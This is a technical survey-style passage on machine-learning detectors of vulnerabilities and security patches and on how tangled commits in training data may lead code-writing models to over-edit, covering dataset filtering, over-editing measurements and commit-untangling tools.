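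In one example, a function opens a file without guarding against links that could redirect it elsewhere. LineVul flagged the function with almost 100% confidence, but the line that opens the file accounted for only 8% of the prediction, while two lines that print an error message accounted for 45%. For all four detectors, confidence was almost uncorrelated with whether the detector had relied on the right lines.

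The 64% to 93% range probably overstates the problem. If the flaw is on one line and a detector highlights that line and one other, the overlap is 0.5, so the prediction counts as untrustworthy. Two of the detectors also take their line scores from attention weights, which show how strongly the model weighted each part of the input. A part with a high weight did not necessarily determine the prediction.

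Nguyen Tung and colleagues built a tool, also called UntrustVul, to warn developers about such predictions. It checks whether the highlighted lines resemble known vulnerable code or affect lines that do. Its F1 scores range from 82% to 94%, but so many of the predictions are untrustworthy that flagging every one would score between 78% and 96%. A better measure is how often the tool ranks an untrustworthy prediction as more suspect than a trustworthy one, which it does 70% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

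### Counting false alarms

Security fixes are rare in ordinary development, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. *From LLMs to Agents* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models and agents detect security patches. An agent using GPT-4o wrongly flagged 14.4% of the commits that were not security patches, and its published scores imply that it found about 41% of those that were.

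Suppose a team runs this agent on 10,000 commits, 100 of which are security fixes. It would find 41 of the fixes and raise 1,426 false alarms, so only 3% of its alerts would be correct. Han and colleagues report 86% precision, but their figures imply that about two thirds of their test commits were security patches.

To avoid this problem, Loose and colleagues adopted a measure from Ding and colleagues. They set each model's threshold so that it wrongly flags at most 0.5% of the commits that are not security fixes, then report the share of fixes it misses. For the team with 10,000 commits, this limit allows about 50 false alarms. A detector that misses 80% of the fixes would find 20, so 29% of its alerts would be correct. When the training and test data came from different projects, every fine-tuned model given only the code missed at least 80% of the fixes, and CodeBERT missed 99%.

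Wrong labels make these results look worse than they are. In the audit, 7.6% of the commits labelled "not a security fix" were security fixes. A perfect detector would flag those too, and each would count as a false positive against the 0.5% budget. Unless it happened to rank the labelled fixes above the unlabelled ones, it could flag only about one real fix in 15 before using up the budget. Loose and colleagues therefore call the measure a conservative estimate of what a detector can do. With whole commits and mixed projects, CodeBERT missed only 39% of the labelled fixes within the same budget, which is further evidence that the commit messages reveal which commits the dataset builders labelled as fixes.

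### Wrong labels, missing evidence or memorised projects

Low scores on code alone have at least three possible explanations. The labels may be wrong, the evidence may lie outside the diff, or the models may have memorised projects instead of learning what fixes look like.

Memorisation is the shortcut with the most direct test, because the group-stratified split changes only how the same commits are divided. Memorisation explains why code-only scores drop from 0.64 to 0.53 under that split, but it does little to explain why the remaining score is so low.

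Loose and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by keeping only the security fixes with a CVE number. An estimated 92% of these labels are correct, so a perfect detector would have an F1 score of about 0.88. Their largest fine-tuned model, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder-Next, scored 0.70 and missed 81% of the fixes within the false-alarm budget, so wrong labels cannot explain the whole shortfall.

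They also trained this model on noisier collections and tested it on the cleaner one. F1 hardly changed, but the share of missed fixes rose from 81% to 85% and then 90% as they added more fixes without CVE numbers. It fell back to 80% when they added commits in other languages, many of them with CVE numbers. The collections differ in size and content as well as noise, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of labels. Still, it suggests that training on wrong labels does some harm, mostly to a detector that must raise few false alarms.

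The evidence that information is missing comes from Loose and colleagues, who examined 50 fixes the model missed in the larger collection and 50 it missed in the one with CVE numbers. Most of the misses in the larger collection were mislabeled commits. In the CVE collection, 54% were real fixes whose diffs contained no decisive sign of a security problem. In one fix they describe, to the authentication software Heimdal, the programmer corrected a check in one function to prevent a crash in another, which the commit did not change.

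Missing information may not be the only obstacle, because supplying more code has brought limited gains. Loose and colleagues added statements that control the changed lines or share data with them, but this brought no consistent improvement. RepoSPD, a system that adds related code from across the repository, raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.66 compared with the model it builds on. Within the false-alarm budget, however, it missed 91% of the fixes, compared with 93% for the earlier model. Either the added code did not include the decisive lines or the models could not use them. Giving a model exactly the code that the human experts found decisive would help to separate these possibilities.

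The best explanation for the high scores in earlier work is that models memorised projects and relied on commit messages that revealed the label. Models still fail on some well-labelled data, most plausibly because their input lacks the evidence they need, although nobody has yet shown that supplying it solves the problem.

### When the answer is in the training data

The pretraining data of large language models may include the test commits and the advisories about them. Loose and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 diffs with no commit messages and no web access, and it repeatedly answered with the correct CVE number or commit identifier. Using different projects for training and testing does not prevent this, since the pretraining data may include commits from both.

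The prompt can also leak the answer. In one set-up that Han and colleagues tested, the prompt included any CVE number assigned to the commit and the source of the record. A commit with a CVE number is almost certainly a security patch, yet average accuracy rose only from 54% to 57%.

Vulnerabilities disclosed after a model's training data ends would make a fairer test, but existing collections contain few of them. Loose and colleagues found only 18 suitable fixes for testing the 355-billion-parameter model GLM-4.7 this way. A dataset that grows every month, such as VulSpot, could supply more, if researchers test each model before its successor has trained on them.

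## What code-writing models learn from mixed commits

Code-writing models learn from whole edits rather than from labels such as "fix" or "vulnerable", so they also learn to reproduce any renaming or reformatting that came with a repair. Researchers have tried cleaning the training data and have measured how much code the models change unnecessarily, but they have hardly connected these two lines of work.

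### Splitting the loss

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a model trains on a commit, it receives the message *m* and the old code *x*. It then assigns a probability to each token *y* of the programmer's actual edit, one after another, with the earlier tokens in view. The training loss for the commit is

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | m, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every token in the edit. The loss is small if the model gave the real tokens high probabilities, and training adjusts the model to make the loss smaller on average.

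Because the loss is a sum, anyone who knew which tokens carried out the fix could split it in two:

L = L(functional tokens) + L(incidental tokens)

The training procedure has no information about which edits in a mixed commit change the code's behavior and which are refactoring or clean-up. If a commit reformats a function call and adds a guard that prevents a crash, a token in the call gets the same weight as a token in the guard.

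In the constructed commit, 2 of the 20 changed lines fix the crash. If all lines were equally long and equally hard to predict, those two lines would account for a tenth of the loss. But they are short and make up only about 6% of the changed characters, ignoring indentation. A team that also wants its model to write tests would count the five test lines too, making 7 of the 20 lines ones it wants the model to learn.

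Some lines are also much easier to predict than others. Once `kept` appears in the first renamed line, the model can predict the other two almost with certainty, so they add little to the loss. Removed lines also add little, because the model only has to copy them. Most of the loss from incidental edits falls on the few tokens that begin an extra edit, where the programmer could have left the code alone.

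The constructed commit also has more incidental changes than most real fixes. But a model's habits probably depend less on the number of incidental lines than on how often programmers make any incidental edits.

### Why a model would copy edits that nobody requested

Suppose that 30% of the commits that fix crashes also rename a variable, and that nothing in the message or the old code shows which ones. At the point where a rename would begin, the model has to give renaming some probability p. Its average loss at that point is

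−0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p is exactly 0.3. The average loss is then 0.61, using natural logarithms. A model that almost never renamed anything, with p = 0.01, would have an average loss of 1.39. Training therefore pushes the model away from restraint and towards renaming as often as the programmers did. More commits of the same kind only bring p closer to 0.3.

Herbold and colleagues estimate that the fixes for 12% to 35% of bugs contain refactoring or unrelated improvements. A model that imitated those commits perfectly would add an unrequested edit to roughly the same share of its repairs.

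Several things could change that rate. If the commit messages mention the renames, the model can learn to rename on request. If programmers mostly rename variables with vague names such as `tmp`, the model can learn to rename those and leave the others alone. The rate also depends on the decoding method. Sampling tokens in proportion to their probabilities would reproduce the 30%, but greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would never begin an edit to which the model assigns only a 30% probability. Later training can also raise or lower the rate.

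All this is predicted from the form of the loss rather than observed. It matters in practice only if commits in large training sets are still mixed after filtering and models make unrequested edits.

### What the filters look at

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder, an open code model with 16 billion parameters, on only 5,000 commits mixed with chat dialogues. The commits came from CommitPackFT, the part of their collection that passed strict filters on the form of the commit message and the number of files. GPT-4 classified about 20% of the Python commits in CommitPackFT as bug fixes.

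Two years later, *Seed-Coder* (2025), a report on a family of 8-billion-parameter models from ByteDance, described a much larger collection of 74 million commits from 140,000 repositories, or about 100 billion tokens after cleaning. The task is close to the one in the formula above. The model receives the commit message, the project's README, its directory structure and five relevant files, and predicts which files changed and how.

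ByteDance's researchers chose repositories with at least 100 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users), 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of activity. These thresholds select established projects, but they don't separate clean commits from mixed ones within a project. The introduction to their report mentions language-model filters for commits, but the section on commits doesn't describe any. The researchers used a model to score ordinary code files for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. If they scored commits on similar criteria, a tidied variable name would probably have raised a commit's score.

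Other teams use commits and pull requests for mid-training, a stage on specialised data between general pretraining and final fine-tuning. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter model mid-trained on about 150 billion tokens, roughly 50 billion of them from merged pull requests. The researchers paired each pull request's combined change with a request, taken from the linked issue or, if there was none, the title. They dropped pull requests that added or deleted files, touched anything other than Python code and documentation, changed more than three Python files, or needed more than five edit blocks.

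Combining the commits can make the tangling worse. A careful programmer might fix a crash in one commit and rename a variable in the next, but combining them puts both changes under an issue that mentions only the crash. Yang and colleagues also built a second set, of about 20 billion tokens, in which each commit keeps its own message and edit. They allowed up to five Python files per commit in this set.

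*daVinci-Dev* (2026) keeps the commits separate too. Its pull requests total 68.6 billion tokens. Its filters remove unmerged pull requests and those created by bots. In the Python part, they also require one to five changed Python files, and 6 million of 13 million pull requests passed. A language model then rewrote short messages such as "fix" or "update" into descriptions of what each commit accomplishes.

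Instead of removing the incidental edit, one can rewrite the commit message to mention it. If the new message says that the commit renames `tmp`, a model that reads the message first can predict the rename and can learn to rename only when told to. In *daVinci-Dev*, however, the descriptions serve as an agent's reasoning, which the agent has to write itself. A model trained to write both the description and the edit may only learn to describe the rename before making it.

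### Sixteen million pull requests

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, give the most detailed account of filtering. They collected 16.4 million pull requests from 274,000 repositories and kept 18.59% of them as the Clean-PR dataset. The table shows why they discarded the rest. A pull request can fall into several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

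| Category | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changes outside core source files | 6,245,784 | 38.06% |
| Suspected bot activity | 4,112,501 | 25.10% |
| Not merged or approved | 4,016,574 | 24.50% |
| Empty original file or empty diff | 2,241,453 | 13.66% |
| Patch failed validation | 675,825 | 4.10% |
| Kept | 3,050,939 | 18.59% |

"Noise" here means that a whole pull request is unsuitable. The table has no category for unrelated edits inside an otherwise good one.

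The validation step doesn't remove them either. Zhu and colleagues converted each diff into search-and-replace blocks, each pairing a piece of old code with its replacement. They applied the blocks to the old file and kept the example only if the result matched the new file exactly. In the constructed commit, blocks that left out the renaming in `clip` would fail this check. The check ensures that the training example reproduces every change the programmer made, whether or not it served the stated purpose.

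Limits on size probably reduce tangling, because smaller changes have less room for unrelated work. From the 3.05 million pull requests, Zhu and colleagues selected those that changed at most five core files, applied limits on length and format, and capped the number from any one repository at 2,000. That left 2.02 million pull requests with 17.7 billion tokens. The average number of changed files fell from 3.0 to 1.7, and the average length of the search-and-replace blocks fell from 130 lines to 59. Nobody has counted how many of the remaining pull requests are mixed.

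The next table shows the result of applying each set of filters to the constructed commit, assuming it came from a merged pull request with a suitable description in a qualifying repository.

| Training set | Main limits on the change itself | Constructed commit |
|---|---|---|
| CommitPackFT | One file, message worded as an instruction | Dropped: two files |
| Seed-Coder | None described | Kept |
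| Kimi-Dev, combined changes | Up to three Python files and five blocks, no new files | Dropped: new file |
| Kimi-Dev, separate commits | Up to five Python files | Kept |
| daVinci-Dev, Python part | One to five Python files | Kept |
| Clean-PR | Up to five core files, no new files | Dropped: new file |

Every filter that drops the commit does so because of the new test file, even though the test is the most useful of the commit's incidental changes. If the programmer had added the test to an existing test file, the commit would pass the Kimi-Dev and Clean-PR filters with all of its renaming and reformatting.

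### What Clean-PR's scores can show

To test their data, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on Clean-PR. For comparison, they trained the same model on pull requests prepared with the methods of StarCoder2, StarCoder's 2024 successor. This second corpus is about the same size, at 17.4 billion tokens, but its looser filters kept configuration files and 36.8% of the raw pull requests, about twice the share that Clean-PR kept.

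After fine-tuning on worked repairs, the model trained on Clean-PR solved 30.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The model trained on the StarCoder2-style data solved 20.4%, and one with no mid-training solved 17.6%. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of 300 issues, the three models solved 24.3%, 15.7% and 11.3%, respectively.

The difference of ten points is large, but filtering is only one of three deliberate differences between the two corpora. Clean-PR uses search-and-replace blocks, whereas the StarCoder2-style corpus uses diffs, in which the model has to get line numbers right. Clean-PR also adds the text of the linked issue to each pull request. Zhu and colleagues tested the format and the issue text separately on the Python part of Clean-PR:

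| Mid-training data | Format | Issue text | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-PR, Python | Search and replace | Yes | 22.3% | 27.8% |
| Clean-PR, Python | Search and replace | No | 20.4% | 25.7% |
| Clean-PR, Python | Diff | Yes | 19.1% | 24.4% |
| StarCoder2-style, all languages | Diff | No | 15.7% | 20.4% |

On Verified, the format accounts for 3.4 points and the issue text for 2.1. If the two effects simply add up, a model trained on Clean-PR's Python part without either would score about 22.3%. That is 1.9 points above the model trained on the less filtered corpus, or nine or ten issues out of 500. The same calculation on Lite leaves a gap of 1.5 points. These small gaps could reflect chance and the choice of languages as well as filtering, since the Clean-PR models in this comparison trained only on Python. They also trained on far fewer tokens, 3.8 billion against 17.4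 billion, so the benefit of filtering could be larger than these gaps.

No row in the table shows the effect of filtering alone, and Zhu and colleagues did not try removing refactoring or other incidental edits from the pull requests. Their results show that how researchers prepare pull requests matters a great deal, but not whether untangling them would help.

The scores allow a comparison of training data but do not measure what the best models can do. Yang and colleagues had already reported 60.4% on the same benchmark in 2025, using a larger model that wrote 40 candidate patches and 40 tests for each issue.

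### Filters that consider purpose

Two smaller datasets come closer to filtering by purpose. In *Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) present TRACE, a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit anywhere in a project. They used the small language model Llama-3-8B to remove commits from its training data if their messages were vague or named several intentions, such as adding a feature while fixing an unrelated bug. They reasoned that such messages make it harder to learn how words relate to edits. About 38,000 commits from 678 repositories remained.

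As they describe it, this filter relies on the commit message, so it catches tangled changes only when the programmer mentions them. "Fix crash on empty list" gives a single purpose, so the constructed commit would pass. The filter may even remove some of the less harmful examples, because a message that mentions both the fix and the clean-up at least gives the model an explanation for both.

In *Next Edit Prediction*, Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025) looked for commits in which the earlier edits make the last one predictable. Starting from 154,019 CommitPackFT commits in seven languages, they kept those that only added lines and did so in at least two blocks, each no longer than five lines and all within 80 lines of one another. This left 3,955 commits. They then used GPT-4o mini to judge whether the last edit in each commit logically continued the earlier ones.

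It accepted 3,211 of them, or 81%, ranging from 70% for C to 92% for Java. One rejected example changed a version number and then an author's email address. According to the paper's introduction, this filtering eliminated 72.8% of incoherent edits, but that figure does not match the counts in the paper's table. If the judgements are right, about a fifth of these very small commits ended with an unrelated edit, even though each touched only one file and had already passed CommitPackFT's filters. Lu, Huo and colleagues do not report checking the judgements by hand.

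As a side effect, the rule against removed lines excludes renames without needing a language model, because a rename always removes the old line. But it also excludes every fix that corrects an existing line, and together with the other rules it discarded more than 97% of the commits.

Neither team tested whether filtering commits by purpose improved the trained model. Liu and colleagues varied only how they represented edits. Lu, Huo and colleagues compared models of different sizes and families, all trained on the filtered data. Training on the 3,955 unfiltered commits would have taken little compute, but it might not have shown much because the two datasets differ by only 744 examples.

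### Measuring over-editing

Over-editing means changing code that the request did not require changing. It is difficult to measure on real bugs because a programmer's own fix may be larger than necessary. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) instead took correct solutions to 400 programming problems and broke each one with small, controlled changes. Undoing those changes is the smallest possible repair, so they could measure how far a model's answer went beyond it.

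Over-editing was widespread in the leading models tested, including strong ones such as GPT-5.5. Models often repaired the bug but rewrote much more than necessary and made the code more complex. Telling them to preserve the existing code reduced over-editing but did not eliminate it. The average excess edit distance, which measures how much more text changed than the repair required, fell by a third, from 0.195 to 0.131. Added complexity fell by 26.6%, and the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose by 2.3 points.

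In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) compared patches from 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified with the developers' own patches for the same issues. Every system wrote larger patches than the developers, and the median system changed 122% more lines. Some of the extra lines are new tests and scripts for reproducing the bug, and the four systems with the largest patches added such files most often. But the median system also raised the number of possible paths through the code by 44% more than the developers did, which suggests that the program's own code became more complicated too.

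Luo and colleagues then looked for features that the systems with large patches had in common:

| Feature of the system | Extra changed lines, compared with developers |
|---|---|
| Revises its patch repeatedly | +406% |
| Does not | +96% |
| Top 12 by issues solved | +223% |
| Bottom 12 | +118% |
| Prompt explicitly asks for a minimal patch | +209% |
| Prompt only hints at it | +50% |
| Prompt does neither | +191% |

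A few very large patches dominate the averages and make them look dramatic, but the statistical effect sizes are small. Luo and colleagues also say the comparison shows association rather than causation, because the systems differ in many ways at once.

Luo and colleagues' results on instructions seem to contradict those of Zhu, Lim and Kan. Zhu, Lim and Kan provide better evidence about what an instruction does, because they tested the same models on the same problems with and without it. Luo and colleagues compared different systems, and some developers may have added the instruction because their system wrote bloated patches. An instruction may also work well for a single function but lose its effect in a long session of searching, editing and testing.

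### Teaching models to change less

*QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) encourages models to limit their edits through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the rewards they receive. The reward depends on both the correctness and the size of the edit. On tests in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing circuits, the method raised a measure of precise repair by up to 34.24% while correctness stayed stable. The paper notes a weakness in judging edits by the proportion of code they change. Changing 1 line out of 3 gets the same score as changing 10 out of 30, although the larger edit gives a reviewer more to read.

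Some teams have added training examples in which the right decision is to leave code alone. Zhu and colleagues blame over-editing partly on irrelevant code in the prompt, which a model may change just because it is there. When they fine-tuned the Clean-PR model, they mixed in files and code regions that another model had wrongly picked out as relevant. For an irrelevant file, the correct answer was "No changes needed". The model solved 30.6% of SWE-bench Verified issues, up from 27.4%, and found the right lines slightly more often. Zhu and colleagues did not measure the size of the patches, so these results are only indirect evidence about over-editing.

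Yang and colleagues did something similar for agents. They had a simulated agent open the wrong file, inserted a remark that it did not need to modify that file, and then had it make the real edit.

Luo and colleagues' tool, RECAP, uses a second, smaller model to shorten a patch after another system has written it. The model receives the issue, the relevant code and the finished patch. It was trained on pairs of overlong and concise patches, some of which came from tangled commits.

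Luo and colleagues started from an existing dataset of 350 single-purpose commits, which earlier researchers had combined into 1,400 artificial tangled commits, and selected the 533 mixtures that included a bug fix. The model receives a mixture and the original fix's commit message, and has to return only the fix. The loss has the same form as before, but the target answer no longer contains the incidental edits, so copying them now raises the loss. This trains the model to remove unrelated changes, using the same kind of tangled commits that could otherwise teach it to over-edit.

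Artificial mixtures are useful because researchers know the right answer. But they are probably easier to separate than real ones, because their parts come from different commits. In a real commit, a programmer may rename a variable and correct a comparison on the same line.

The tangled commits make up about a tenth of the 5,540 training examples. Another 1,227 are pairs of correct solutions to small programming problems, one closer to the original code than the other. The remaining 3,780 come from SWE-bench's training data. For most of these, Luo and colleagues had GPT-5.2 pad developers' patches with needless helper functions, renamed variables and stray whitespace, or write long patches from scratch. They also included some concise patches that the model being trained should return unchanged.

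The table shows the results of using RECAP to trim every patch from four repair systems. The size columns give the average number of changed lines relative to the developers' patches.

| Repair system | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Size before | Size after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 254 | 258 | +18% | −10% |
| SWE-agent | 333 | 357 | +691% | +25% |
| Moatless | 354 | 350 | +133% | +5% |
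| OpenHands | 359 | 363 | +127% | −3% |

Luo and colleagues report an average fall from +242% to +4%, mostly due to SWE-agent. Part of SWE-agent's fall probably comes from deleting test files and scripts, which 43 of its 333 successful patches contained. The number of solved issues hardly changed for the other three systems, but trimming still broke some working patches. With OpenHands, for example, it broke 19 and repaired 23 that had been failing.

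Other ways of getting smaller patches solved fewer issues. When Luo and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to trim the same patches, each system lost 29 to 44 solved issues. With a tool for untangling commits, each lost 160 to 217, often because the tool removed code that the fix needed. The method from *QiMeng-PRepair* solved 49 to 102 fewer issues than the original systems, but the comparison is harsh because it had to write each repair from scratch with a small model trained on single functions, whereas RECAP began with a patch that a stronger system had already written.

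When trained only to imitate concise patches, the model solved an average of 276 issues across the four systems, fewer than the 293 it solved with no special training, because it removed necessary code as well as unnecessary code. A second stage trained it to prefer the developer's patch to a larger one of its own, which raised the average to 332. Luo and colleagues say this stage taught the model not to cut too much. Since the rejected patches were always larger, it may instead have taught the model more about what a correct fix looks like.

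They tested the two stages but not the three sources of data, so it is unclear whether the 533 tangled commits made any difference.

### Whether tangled commits cause over-editing

No published experiment appears to have tested whether training on tangled commits makes a model over-edit. The teams that compared or filtered training data did not measure unnecessary edits, and the teams that measured them did not vary how tangled the training commits were.

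The circumstantial evidence is mixed, but some of it fits the prediction that models make incidental edits because programmers did. Models over-edit, and the filters used on the largest collections let mixed commits through. Horikawa and colleagues found that agents also make many small refactorings that their commit messages don't mention, and renaming a variable is a common one.

However, training on commits may teach models to change less code overall. StarCoder fixed 8.7% of the bugs in a Python repair test before Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned it and 30.4% afterwards, and training without their commits gave much lower scores. They suggest that the commits had "likely taught" it to make small, targeted changes. They measured only whether the repairs passed tests, so this is also a guess. It is plausible because even a messy commit leaves most of a file unchanged. A model that has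 mainly learned to write whole functions may instead rewrite the function it was asked to repair.

Over-editing may have other causes too. In the reinforcement learning that Yang and colleagues used, a patch gets the full reward if it passes the tests and none otherwise, so an unnecessary rename that breaks nothing doesn't lower the reward. An agent that revises its patch several times may also leave in code from failed attempts. Datasets whose builders keep only changes that pass tests can also contain unnecessary edits, because passing the tests confirms that a fix works but not that every edit was needed.

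A fairly simple experiment could test this directly. Researchers would take several thousand clean, single-purpose fixes and make three versions of the dataset, adding a harmless rename to 0%, 10% or 30% of the fixes at random and leaving the commit messages unchanged. They would then train a copy of the same model on each version and test it on planted bugs like those of Zhu, Lim and Kan. If the reasoning from the loss is right, models trained on more renames should add unrequested renames to more of their repairs when the researchers sample answers, and the increase should be much smaller under greedy decoding. Giving each model the same reinforcement learning afterwards would show whether the effect survives the later stages of training.

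## Labelling the purpose of a commit and splitting mixed ones

That experiment would need thousands of commits that contain only a fix. Reading commits by hand is too slow to find that many, so researchers have tried to automate two tasks, naming the purposes of a commit and working out which changed lines serve each one. They have mostly studied these tasks separately, so a tool might correctly label the constructed commit "fix, refactor, test" without sorting its lines. Another might sort the lines correctly without identifying which group is the fix.

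### One label per commit

The simplest scheme still in use is Swanson's division into corrective, adaptive and perfective work. Language models apply it well without training for the task. In *Agentic Repository Mining*, Härtel (2026) tested three models on 129 commits that earlier researchers had labelled by hand. The models matched the human labels on 88% to 94% of the commits. The earlier researchers had reported 76% for a classifier trained on commit messages.

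Access to the code brought no improvement. Models that saw only the commit message scored 88% to 94%, while agents that could explore the whole repository scored 89% to 90%. The human labels may explain part of this. One commit was labelled "corrective" and its message mentions a fix to `list.size == 0`, but the diff fixed no bug. It only replaces that test with the equivalent `list.isEmpty()` and changes some logging. At least two of the main approaches disagreed with the human label on 15 commits, and Härtel judged the human label clearly right in only one of them.

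The ten Conventional Commits types are harder to apply, and annotators have particular trouble with "perf" (faster code) and "chore" (miscellaneous upkeep). *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* therefore reduces the ten types to seven. It merges "perf" and "style" into "refactor" and drops "chore", which leaves "feat", "fix", "refactor", "docs", "test", "build" and "ci". Under its rules for overlaps, a change is labelled "feat", "fix" or "refactor" only if it affects the program's behaviour or structure. Otherwise the label names the thing that changed, so a rewritten comment is "docs" and a repair to a broken test is "test".

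The smaller scheme is more consistent, but it hides a distinction that dataset builders need. The renaming in `clip` and the reformatting in `report` both become "refactor", although a simple filter can remove whitespace changes but not renames. The rules also don't help with tangled commits, because they only determine which label fits a single change.

### Several labels per commit

The same researchers tested whether models can name every purpose in a commit. They found no public collection of tangled commits labelled with these types, so they built one from single-purpose commits in a hand-labelled corpus. They made each mixture by joining the diffs and messages of two to five commits of different types from one project. The dataset has 1,750 commits, with 350 for each number of purposes from one to five. They trained the models on 1,400 commits and tested them on the other 350, which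 came from different projects.

They measured errors by Hamming loss. A model in effect makes seven yes-or-no predictions per commit, one for each type, and the loss is the share that are wrong. If a model labelled the constructed commit "fix, docs", it would wrongly include "docs" and miss "refactor" and "test", for a loss of 3/7, or 0.43.

The table compares GPT-4.1, by then an old model, with the released and fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. The last column shows the loss from labelling every commit in the row with no types or with all seven, whichever is lower.

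| Purposes | GPT-4.1 | Qwen | Qwen, fine-tuned | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| All | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

The fine-tuned model gets about 0.7 of the seven answers wrong per commit, and GPT-4.1 gets about 1.1 wrong. Much of the apparent difficulty of commits with three or four purposes comes from the measure, since the last column follows the same curve. When a commit has five of the seven types, a model that names too many can add at most two wrong ones.

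Commit messages lowered the fine-tuned model's loss from 0.15 to 0.10. This probably overstates their value, because each artificial message combines the messages of all the parts and so describes every purpose. A message like "Fix crash on empty list" describes only one of its commit's three purposes. For such commits, the loss of 0.15 without messages may be a better guide to the model's performance, and an incomplete message could make the model less accurate by biasing it towards the one purpose mentioned.

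Results may also be weaker than the average on the types that matter most here, but the researchers did not report scores by type. They point out that file paths alone often identify tests, documentation, build files and automated checks, whereas separating "fix" from "refactor" requires understanding the edit.

### Splitting as a grouping problem

Commit untangling separates the changes in a commit by purpose without needing to name the purposes. Most tools build a graph in which each node is a changed line, statement or hunk. An edge links two nodes when there is evidence that the changes belong together, and often has a weight for the strength of that evidence. The tool then divides the nodes into groups, ideally one for each purpose.

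A common way to form the groups is agglomerative clustering. Every change starts as its own group, and the tool repeatedly merges the two most closely related groups until no pair is related strongly enough to meet a threshold. The number of groups depends on this threshold, so the number of purposes doesn't have to be specified in advance. A low threshold produces a few large groups that may still be mixed, and a high one produces many fragments.

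The main systems differ mostly in what they accept as evidence.

**Location and history.** Herzig and Zeller split mixed commits by combining several simple signals, including how far apart two changes are in the project's folders, how often the same files had changed together before, and whether one function calls the other. These signals are easy to compute, but they can group clean-up with a fix because programmers often tidy the code right next to it.

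**Data and control flow.** A program dependency graph connects two statements if one uses a value the other sets, or runs only when the other's condition holds. In 2015, Barnett and colleagues grouped changes using, among other links, those between a variable's definition and its uses. Flexeme, from 2020, merges the graphs from before and after a commit, so that removed and added statements appear in the same graph.

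Flexeme also adds variable names to the graph. Programmers tend to use similar names for related things, so shared names can link statements that exchange no data.

**Learned similarity.** UTANGO (2022) uses a neural network to turn each changed statement into a list of numbers that reflects its surroundings in the graph, then clusters the lists. It also groups near-identical edits made in different places. HD-GNN (2024) learns from a graph that records references between parts of the program as well as between statements.

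Program structure is imperfect evidence of purpose. A commit to the Linux tool set shadow-maint changed the type of the variable `pw` and, separately, replaced a call to the wrong function, whose result is stored in `pw`. The shared variable links two unrelated repairs. Conversely, three edits in a commit to the search engine Elasticsearch have one purpose but no data or control link. They create a new index in one loop of a test, search it in a second and delete it in a third.

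Hou, Tan and colleagues (2025) read 734 commits from two C# projects for *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning*. They found related changes that a dependency graph doesn't link in 71% of the commits from one project and 62% from the other. Reformatting is an extreme case because it changes no data or control flow, so the graph gives a tool no basis for putting a reformatted line in one group rather than another.

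### Language models as evidence

Hou and colleagues' system, ColaUntangle, uses language models to judge which changes in a commit are related. One agent looks for data and control links. Its input is a reduced graph that contains only the changed statements, with a direct edge between two of them wherever a chain of unchanged code connects them. A second agent looks for similar edits, shared goals and cosmetic changes, and its input also includes the unchanged statements next to each change. Each agent proposes a way to group the changes. A third agent combines the two proposals, and the first two then accept the result or object to it. This process can run for up to three rounds and took 1.4 on average.

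*ATOMIZER* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels the parts of a commit before grouping them. It cuts the commit into small pieces of connected changes, each with the unchanged lines needed to understand it. A language model describes what each piece changes, how that affects the program and why the programmer probably did it, then assigns a category such as "Bug Fix", "Refactoring" or "Test". The system then groups pieces with similar aims, comparing only those in the same category. Finally, a reviewing agent looks for pieces that don't fit their group and sends them back for regrouping.

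Atomizer's category rule places a fix and its test in different categories, so the system can never put them together. This separation suits training data for fault detectors but not for models that write patches, which can learn from the test.

### Splitting the constructed commit

Following data and control flow by hand works well on the constructed commit. In `mean`, the new condition controls the new `return None`, so the two lines of the guard belong together. In `clip`, the first line sets `kept` and the next two use it, so those three lines also belong together. The old and new `print_table` calls use only the parameters of `report`, so they are linked to each other and to no other change. The test calls `mean`, so a tool that follows imports between files would group it with the guard.

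The result is three groups: the fix with its test, the renaming, and the reformatting. Grouping by location would have worked less well, because the three edits in `stats.py` are only a few lines apart. Grouping by shared names could also have put unrelated edits together, because all three functions have a parameter called `values`.

Most researchers score a split by the share of changed statements that end up in the right group. The groups have no names, so scoring requires pairing each one with a group in the reference answer. The next table shows scores for several splits of the constructed commit, measured against a reference with four groups (fix, renaming, reformatting and test). These scores count lines instead of statements and use the pairing that gives the highest score.

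| Split | Lines in the right group | Other lines grouped with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 7 of 20 (35%) | 18 |
| One group per file | 12 of 20 (60%) | 13 |
| Fix, test, all tidying together | 14 of 20 (70%) | 0 |
| Data and control flow, following imports | 18 of 20 (90%) | 5 |
| One group per hunk | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 |

The score is a poor guide to how well a split isolates the fix. Splitting by file scores 60% but leaves the fix mixed with 13 lines of tidying. Putting all the tidying in one group scores only 70%, although it isolates the fix perfectly. Someone collecting clean fixes would do better to measure how many lines in the "fix" group belong to the fix, and how many lines of the fix are missing from that group.

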